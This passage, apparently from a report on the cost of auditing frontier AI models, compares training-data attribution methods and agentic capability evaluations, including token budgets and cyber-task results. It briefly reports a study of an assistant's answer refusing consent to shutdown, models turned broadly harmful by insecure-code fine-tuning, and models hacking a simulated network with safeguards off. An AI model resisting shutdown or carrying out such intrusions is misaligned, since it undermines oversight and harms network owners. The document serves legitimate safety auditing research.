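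EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the inverse feasible to compute by treating each layer separately and assuming that, within a layer, the inputs and the gradients at the output vary independently. A layer of the reference model with 16,384 inputs and 65,536 outputs has a curvature matrix of about 10^18 entries. EK-FAC approximates it using two matrices with 4.6 billion entries in total, then measures the curvature again along the directions those matrices define. The approximation omits all interaction between layers, and any dependence between inputs and output gradients that the second measurement doesn't recover. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to scale influence functions from models of 300 million parameters to one of 52 billion, though only for the weights in feed-forward blocks.

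EK-FAC still has to recompute every candidate document's gradient for each new batch of queries. Projection methods instead store compressed gradients. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter. Two later methods, LoGRA and TrackStar, shrink the rows and columns of each layer's gradient separately, which keeps the random matrices small. Random projection guarantees that the dot product of two shortened gradients is an unbiased estimate of the dot product of the originals. But these methods also estimate and invert the curvature in the shortened space, and the guarantee doesn't cover the inverse.

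Stored gradients can take up far more space than the training text. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed 575 GiB to index WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 119 million tokens, using LoGRA at its most accurate setting. That is roughly a thousand times the size of the text. Their own method, LoRIF, compresses the gradients further. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shrinking each side of the gradient by a factor of eight leaves a table of 36,864 numbers. LoRIF approximates this table as a single column times a single row, which takes 480 numbers to store. On GPT-2, this captures only 30–38% of the gradient's squared size, but the space saved makes it possible to shrink each side less beforehand. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature.

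The simplest option is to drop the curvature term and use the plain dot product of the two gradients. The score then no longer discounts directions in which nearly every document has a large gradient, so a document's generic resemblance to the query counts as much as any specific resemblance.

### The bill for the reference model

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One exact leave-one-out effect | 40 trillion | $174 million |
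| Gradients for the whole training set | 40 trillion | $167 million |
| The same, reading only the first 512 tokens of each document | 10 trillion | $43 million |
| Gradients for a filtered pool | 5 billion | $21,000 |
| Fitting EK-FAC, two passes over 100,000 documents of 512 tokens | 102 million | $430 |

A gradient pass over the whole corpus takes essentially as much compute as training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same point about ranking all the pretraining data for a single query. They spread the compute over about 80 queries at a time and sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. Computing the curvature took little compute by comparison.

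With an index, the auditor computes the gradients only once. LoRIF's smaller index for Apertus-70B, an open model, takes 334 GiB for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of up to 512 tokens. At the same size per document, 20 billion documents would need about 2 petabytes. Splitting every document into 512-token pieces to cover all the text would raise this to 7 petabytes, and the reference model's wider layers would raise it further unless the auditor compressed the gradients more. Searching the index is cheap by comparison. Li and colleagues scored 1,000 queries against the Apertus index in 223 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, searching 2 petabytes would take about 325 GPU-hours, or $800. A developer could build such an index during training, when it computes gradients anyway, but those gradients would come from weights that were still changing.

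An auditor without an index has to choose which 5 billion tokens to examine. Grosse and colleagues filtered by overlapping words. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, used numerical summaries of the text to filter by similar meaning. Computing these summaries for the reference model's whole corpus with a 100-million-parameter model would cost about $14,000.

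A filter risks removing the documents that make influence functions worth using. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and another about a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer, so a search for shared words could easily have excluded them.

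A random pool avoids this bias but leaves out almost all of the corpus. A pool of five billion tokens holds 2.5 million documents. If none of them scores above a given threshold, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.2 documents per million score above it, but the full corpus could still contain up to 24,000 such documents.

### How well do the scores predict retraining?

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation that Kreer and colleagues used. Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of WikiText-103 and trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on each half. For each query, they ranked the halves by the total influence score of their documents and compared that ranking with the ranking by actual loss. The LDS is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing.

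| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, largest index | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, largest index | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| TrackStar, largest index | 575 GiB | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| LoRIF, medium index | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, smallest index | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |

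Even the best score is modest. Compression explains much of the difference between EK-FAC and the small indexes. With the medium index's projection and curvature settings but uncompressed gradients, the LDS was 0.35 instead of 0.21, but this took 138 times the storage. Leaving out the curvature lowered the score most here. Omitting it mattered much less in Kreer and colleagues' retraining test on a smaller language model, so an auditor can't assume the same drop on another model.

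Halving the dataset is a large change, so Li and colleagues also measured the effect of removing single sequences. They took 1,024 training sequences and removed 50 of them, one at a time. They trained on the full set and on each of the 50 reduced sets with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's 0.36. If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.40 means that the higher-scoring of two sequences has the larger effect about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

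The results look more useful for groups of documents. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring sequences for a query from a training set of 232,585 and retrained. The model's perplexity on the query (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by about 0.9 on average over ten queries. Losing 0.06% of the data should hardly matter, so the choice of sequences must explain most of the rise. When they removed the lowest-scoring 1% instead, perplexity fell by about 0.7, even though the model had less data and fewer training steps.

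### A substitute test for large models

An LDS of this design takes 500 training runs, each on half the data. For the reference model's pretraining data, those runs would cost $43.5 billion. Li and colleagues also call it infeasible for their 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, but they were tracing fine-tuning data, for which the runs are much cheaper. One pass over Apertus's 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, at 512 tokens each, takes about 570 H100-hours, so 500 runs on half the data would cost roughly $355,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a university group with a few GPUs could not.

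They report a tail-patch score instead of LDS. For each query, they take the highest-scoring documents (8 for the smaller model, 48 for the larger), train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much more probable the query's answer becomes. On Apertus-70B the increase was 0.18% for LoGRA and 0.39% for LoRIF's larger index.

This test shows whether a little more training on the documents would help now, which is close to what the damped formula estimates, but not whether the model learned the answer from them. Li and colleagues defend it by showing that tail-patch and LDS rise together across gradient methods on GPT-2 small. But a single training step raises an answer's probability roughly in proportion to the gradient dot product, so the test may give higher scores to methods that select documents with large dot products. The plain dot product reached 75% of LoGRA's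 tail-patch score on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 18% of LoGRA's LDS on GPT-2 small. The models and data differ, so this isn't proof, but an auditor should hesitate to treat a good tail-patch score as evidence about retraining.

### Two runs on the same data give two models

An exact retraining would cost $174 million and still give a noisy estimate of a document's effect. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on an answer by 0.001 on average, but the loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. To measure the effect to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 800 independent pairs of runs, at a cost of $278 billion. Giving both runs in a pair the same starting weights and data order, as Li and colleagues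 did, reduces the noise but may not remove it.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should therefore target the distribution of outputs over training runs. A document can change that distribution drastically without moving its average. For example, if removing a document made half the runs give a harmful answer more often and the other half less often by the same amount, the average would not change.

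The estimates also vary with the randomness in training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that classical influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when the researchers reshuffled the training data. TRAK addresses this by averaging the scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset, which approximates the expected leave-one-out effect. Training ten versions of the reference model, each on half the data, would cost $870 million. The average would also describe a typical model, whereas an auditor usually wants to know about the one the developer has released.

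### Following one training run step by step

Trajectory-based attribution aims at that one model. It estimates what would have happened if the developer had repeated the same run, with the same starting weights and data order, and left out a single example at the step where it appeared. For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate *η*, the estimated change in query loss is

*η*_*s* ∇*ℓ*(*q*, *θ*_*T*)ᵀ [∏ (*I* − *η*_*t* *H*_*t*)] ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*_*s*)

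The product covers the steps between step *s*, when the example appeared, and step *T*, when the run ended. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the disturbance. In a direction with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step shrinks it by 0.1%, so 37% remains after 1,000 steps. The derivation doesn't assume that training converges or that the loss is convex. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions are a limit of this kind of calculation, which justifies them without assuming a convex loss.

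But the formula is wrong for most modern models, because developers train them with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and rescales each weight's update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with reruns. On GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the reruns from 0.48 to 0.84.

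Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. For Llama 3.2-1B, the AdamW version's correlation fell from 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 to 0.28 at 6 × 10^−6. Liu and colleagues compared several methods at three model sizes, again by rank correlation with reruns.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
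|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW version, all weights | 0.85 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW version, a random sample of weights | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE, which follows the run in a few segments | 0.77 | 0.28 | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

These numbers are much better than LoRIF's 0.40 on GPT-2, but the task was far easier. Each run lasted 16 steps, on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. At 40 million tokens per step, the reference model would train for a million steps, and the estimates would be worst for the documents it trained on first. The method also needs the optimiser's internal state at the step where each example appeared. An auditor who arrives after training can't use the method unless the developer recorded that state or can replay the run.

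Deng and colleagues derived a formula for estimating the error in the scores, which is rare in this field. The formula requires only the original run, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the true error. An auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust, but it only ranks the errors and doesn't put an upper bound on them.

### Does a high score mean that the document is about the same thing?

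The documents that an attribution method lists as influential may not be the sources of a model's answer, though people tend to read them that way. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested this for fine-tuning examples. They took five question sets, on subjects from trivia to school mathematics, wrote out the answers in seven formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters, and compared the gradients. Gradients from different question sets had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after correction for noise, when the answers had the same type of format. When the same questions had different types of answer format, the similarity was about zero. This held for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and throughout training.

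An auditor tracing the source of a harmful answer written in bullet points may therefore get a list of harmless documents that also use bullet points. Kim and colleagues found this kind of skew in data selected by LESS, a published method for choosing fine-tuning examples. When the target was multiple-choice, LESS picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. Their experiments used plain gradient similarity on question-and-answer data, so methods that correct for curvature might do better on ordinary documents.

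In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When one document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time, and TRAK about 90%. When 50 documents stated each fact, EK-FAC's top 50 contained 45% of the right ones, and TRAK's fewer than 10%. Irrelevant documents that copied the question's wording reduced TRAK's accuracy almost to zero. BM25, a keyword search, did well throughout, partly because the facts contained distinctive made-up names.

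Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the choice of loss. The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model predicts a fact with 99% confidence, the words that state the fact contribute only 1% of their potential gradient, and the gradient from the rest of the document outweighs theirs. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The fix adds almost no compute, but it moves the score further from an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

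A document can have a tiny leave-one-out effect even if the model learned a fact partly from it. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes little because 49 remain, just as patching one of two backup heads has no effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on pretraining data by training GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checking whether the scores picked out those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the construction or fact. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers to factual questions among the 500 most influential of 5 million documents. They found the answer for 55% of questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter one. For mathematical questions they almost never found it, even when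 it was somewhere in the sample. The top documents often showed how to do that kind of calculation, which they take as evidence that the models had learned a procedure. That is plausible, and it would make the method more informative than keyword search, but a weak method could also miss the answers.

### Scores as leads

For many purposes, an auditor needs only a ranking of documents, not the exact amount each one changed the loss. The ranking is enough to choose a short list worth reading or a set whose removal would make the model safer. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a simplified version of LoRIF. That version drops the curvature and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which let it process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s, for $20 at the reference price.

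The first test used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Gradients from the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions should resemble gradients from the insecure code more than gradients from matched secure code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 87% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60% of the time for a Qwen model, which is not far above chance. Since the two sets of code looked alike, differences in format can't easily explain the Mistral result.

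They then removed the 20% of examples in a public fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. When models were trained on the remainder, the success rate of an automated jailbreaking method fell by up to 22%, a better result than filtering with a language model as judge, and the models largely kept their other abilities. This is convincing because retraining measures the effect of removing the whole set, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of any single score. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that removing the fine-tuning documents EK-FAC ranked highest hurt accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

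An auditor can afford this check when the suspect data comes from fine-tuning, because retraining the reference model on 3.8 million examples of 512 tokens costs about $8,000 per pass. If the suspect data comes from pretraining, the check costs $174 million unless she uses a smaller model, which may have learned different things from that data.

Attribution scores are much weaker evidence when a developer uses them to argue that certain data, such as pirated books or weapons manuals, did not contribute to an answer. Low scores could also result from duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, a difference in format, or heavy compression. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes another risk, that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports their claim and ignore the others. An auditor can guard against this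 by fixing the method and its settings before anyone sees the scores, and by planting a few known documents in the fine-tuning data to see whether the method finds them.

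## What does a capability evaluation of a frontier model cost?

An auditor can run a capability evaluation without seeing the model's weights, gradients or training data. For frontier models the tasks are increasingly long, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and the model attempts them as an agent. A program called a scaffold sends the model the task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The bill is

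cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + machines

The model calls for an evaluation of 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, cost $1,000 at $2 per million tokens. Tokens per attempt vary the most, from around 100,000 in some published evaluations to 100 million in others.

### What evaluators have paid

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. The average run cost about $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that testing it would cost about $20,000.

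Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices, as of April 2026, for running one agent through a whole benchmark. The prices range widely because the models, scaffolds and token limits differ.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Solve 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12–625 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–2,829 |
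| RE-Bench | Solve seven AI research engineering problems | $140–840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

Spending more on an evaluation doesn't reliably produce a higher score. On GAIA, one agent answered 28.5% of the questions correctly for $2,828, while another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

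Grading can be a large part of an evaluation's cost. PaperBench's $9,500 includes about $8,000 for the agent's model calls and $1,320 for a small model that checks the work against thousands of criteria. Grading with OpenAI's larger o1 model would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the agent's calls. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, a 2026 test of shopping assistants, used one model to play the customer and another to judge the conversation. Together, these two models used 347,000 tokens per trial, compared with the agent's 417,000.

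Hardware adds the most to the cost of an evaluation when the task involves training a model. In MLE-Bench, the agent has a GPU for 24 hours per competition. The GPUs account for about $2,700 of the $5,500 total, and a token limit doesn't cap that spending.

Prices for recent models are in a similar range. *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents on building interactive simulations from videos. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 cost about $14 per task, while GPT-6 Astra, which had the second-highest score, cost about $6. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications. Its costs include retries but not hosting the applications.

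| Scaffold and model | Cost of 300 tasks | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | About $800 | 25.3% | $10.54 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 | 55.7% | $4.12 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | $386 | 62.3% | $2.07 |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | $340 | 60.7% | $1.87 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | $166 | 62.3% | $0.89 |

Grading the coding agents' work (every row except the first) cost less than $4 per evaluation. Scripts can check many of the criteria by looking up an application's final state, and a small, inexpensive model judges the rest.

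### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the scaffold resends the task history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call contains 100,000 tokens, and the 100 calls add up to about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input.

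Evaluators limit this growth with compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. If compaction keeps the average history at 65,000 tokens, an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens can make about 770 calls.

Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, because they can store the intermediate results in a cache. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Token budgets usually don't reflect this difference. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), for example, gave agents 100 million tokens per task and counted cached tokens in full. At the Opus price, 50 million input tokens could cost between $25 and $250, depending on how many came from the cache.

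### The same test with a different scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the model on these games with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacted long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
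|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

An auditor who used only the standard scaffold would have paid more and seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. Reducing the model's reasoning also raised the cost with both scaffolds, perhaps because a model that plans less needs more moves.

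The ARC comparison isolates the scaffold's effect unusually well because both scaffolds used the same model. Kapoor and colleagues report a larger cost gap between two agents that scored within two percentage points of each other on a web-browsing benchmark. One cost $171 and the other $1,577. But those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole ninefold difference.

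Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard scaffold, since it lets them compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should use the scaffold with which the model performs best.

### Harder tasks need more tokens

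In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how much the token budget affects the result. AISI tested six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for 12 models in all. It let each agent use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. It also used compaction and let agents submit new answers after a failed one. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions.

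On the five non-cyber benchmarks, they compared scores at the usual published budget with scores at their own limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Most of the newer ones |
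| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for them. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research and extends it, suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

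Some of the gain comes from feedback rather than from the tokens themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. A real user with an exam question wouldn't have that feedback, but an attacker would, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, because AISI changed how long the agents could keep working rather than how much they reasoned. An agent can waste tokens by overthinking a single step and still benefit from having time to recover from a mistake.

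AISI's explanation for the gains is that longer tasks require more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the researchers took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved the task and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens ≈ *c* × (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person eight hours therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are only a rough guide. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, and the data can't include tasks that no agent has solved.

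A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks, which would be about six in a set of 78. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### How the budget changes the forecast

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as its 80% time horizon, the length of the tasks it would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

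If tokens had been the only limit, then under the power law a twentyfold larger budget would have raised the horizon at least twentyfold. The estimate rose only sevenfold, so many failures on longer tasks must have had other causes. Even so, an official might well treat a model that can do two hours of an expert's hacking work differently from one that can do two working days of it.

The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI had previously estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months.

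AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit in its long-running series so that results stay comparable over time, but it warns that this limit understates what frontier models can do. The lower limit is reasonable for comparing models under fixed conditions, but not for estimating how much harm the newest model could do.

### What a score under a token limit can prove

McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so they can plot the share of attempts that succeeded within any given token budget. This takes no extra runs, because an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent would have succeeded within 2 million or 10 million, provided it doesn't change its strategy to suit the limit.

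The curve can't fall, because a solved task stays solved. If it is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model would achieve with more tokens. To measure how fast it is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues use

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score in percentage points and *g* is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. If the score rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 61.5% at 50 million, *g* is about 5 points. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. By this measure, all ten models they examined on the main set of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

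Suppose a model succeeds on 12% of dangerous tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is below the auditor's 20% threshold. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If each doubling adds 3 percentage points, the model would reach 25% at 50 million tokens. Running more attempts at the lower limit would make the 12% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show that the model crosses the threshold with a larger budget.

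A capped score can therefore prove that a model is over a threshold, subject to the usual sampling error, but not that it is under one. A flat curve is better evidence that the model is under the threshold, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a plateau may reflect the scaffold and disappear with a better one. A capped score is also a lower bound only if an attempt counts as successful when any of its answers is right. If only the last answer counts, a longer attempt can score worse because the model may replace a good answer with a worse one, as models sometimes did on HealthBench.

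Readers of published scores often can't make this judgement. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources for the five non-cyber benchmarks, 69% didn't state a token limit and 93% didn't state a cost limit.

### What would it cost to test the reference model?

Suppose an auditor gives the reference model 78 cyber tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. (How many tasks and attempts she needs depends on the claim she wants to support, which is the subject of the next section.) The 780 attempts use up to 39 billion tokens:

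2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.9 × 10^10) = 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The evaluation takes about 21,700 H100-hours and costs $54,000, or 0.03% of the cost of the training run. Training a feature dictionary for one layer costs almost exactly the same.

An outside auditor normally pays the provider's list price, not the cost of the compute. The reference model has no list price, but the prices *TraceBench* gives for three commercial models are a rough guide. The estimates below assume that 97% of the tokens are input, as in *CFAgentBench*. Those in the last column also assume that 90% of all tokens are read from the cache.

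| Price | No caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, compute only | $54,000 | $5,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, list price | $90,000 | $27,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, list price | $218,000 | $60,000 |
| GPT-5.5, list price | $224,000 | $66,000 |

The compute figure with caching excludes the memory needed to store the cached results, and both compute figures are for chips that run efficiently. At the Opus price, the auditor pays about four times the cost of the compute without caching and eleven times the cost with it. A developer can therefore probably run the same evaluation for much less than an outsider, though these ratios don't measure profit margins because the commercial models may be larger or smaller than the reference model.

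A model that isn't on sale yet has no list price. The auditor needs the developer to grant access, and the two negotiate a price, which can be zero if the developer provides free credits.

AISI's own costs were lower than these estimates. With a limit of 50 million tokens, its attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, 780 attempts would cost $7,800. The total depends on how capable the model is, because attempts that succeed early don't use the rest of their token budget. Evidence that a model can't do something is the most expensive to collect, because attempts that keep failing run to the limit. At the $60 maximum, 780 such failures would cost about $47,000.

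By any of these estimates, one set of cyber tasks would cost less than a quarter of the $1 million starting price of an AAL-2 audit, or less than 7% with caching. An auditor would also need to test other dangerous abilities, try several scaffolds and repeat the work for each new version of the model.

### Why falling prices don't help in time

The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used six benchmarks to compare the prices of models that reached the same score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rate across all score levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will last. These are prices per token, so the saving on a whole task is smaller if the cheaper model uses more tokens.

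If prices fell 40-fold per year, the $60,000 evaluation would cost $1,500 a year later. But that lower price would be for testing a different model that was as capable as the first. An auditor has to test the model the developer is about to release and pay the current price of running it. If she waited a year, the public would have had the model for most of that time.

The price of running frontier models also rises 3- to 18-fold per year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance falls (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025, *The Price of Progress*). On four of six benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for tasks that older ones could already solve. But once a model solves nearly every task in a test, evaluators need harder tasks to find its limits, and those take more tokens.

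An attempt at a harder test doesn't always cost more. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, although a setup error had given it a head start. The institute now needs a harder network to find out where the model fails, and the token price doesn't include the cost of building one.

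In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI expects thorough and timely testing of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. He argues that skipping these tests would make it harder to foresee what AI will soon be able to do, because a capability that is expensive today soon becomes affordable to many more people. Falling prices are also a reason not to base a test's budget on what an attacker would pay today. If prices fall 40-fold in a year, a break-in that now takes $400 of model calls will cost $10, so an auditor who stops each attempt at $10 today would miss an attack that almost anyone could afford a year later.

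## What can a cheaper capability evaluation no longer show?

The evaluation in the previous section used 78 cyber tasks with ten attempts at each and cost $54,000 in compute. An auditor with $5,000 could use fewer tasks, make fewer attempts, stop attempts early or replace the tasks with quick questions. She would still get a score, possibly the same one, but it would support fewer conclusions.

### Fewer tasks

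Auditors can use much less compute on static benchmarks, where a model just answers each question. Hugging Face describes research on HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios, in which using 100 to 200 times less compute left the ranking of models nearly unchanged. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, uses 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, a knowledge test, to estimate a model's score with an error of about 2%.

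Most of that second saving comes from random sampling. If a model gets half the questions right, about 400 random questions would give the same average error as the selected ones. So random sampling shortens the test by a factor of 35, and selection shortens it by a further factor of four. A random sample is also unbiased, and the auditor can calculate its margin of error. Selected questions lack both properties because the method picks and weights them according to how earlier models answered.

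Selecting questions therefore requires results from enough earlier models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted full scores from 5% of the questions more accurately than rival methods when it had results from 30 earlier models, but its method performed poorly with very few. The predictions can also fail when the new model is stronger than the earlier ones. When *Zipbench* (2026) tested six methods on extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones, their average errors ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. An auditor can't measure her own error without running the full benchmark.

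Agent benchmarks allow much smaller cuts, which Hugging Face puts at a factor of 2 to 3.5. They have fewer tasks to begin with. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks with between 45 and 307 tasks each. Which agents solved one task is also a poor guide to which will solve another. The average correlation between two tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so an auditor can't easily use one task in place of several others.

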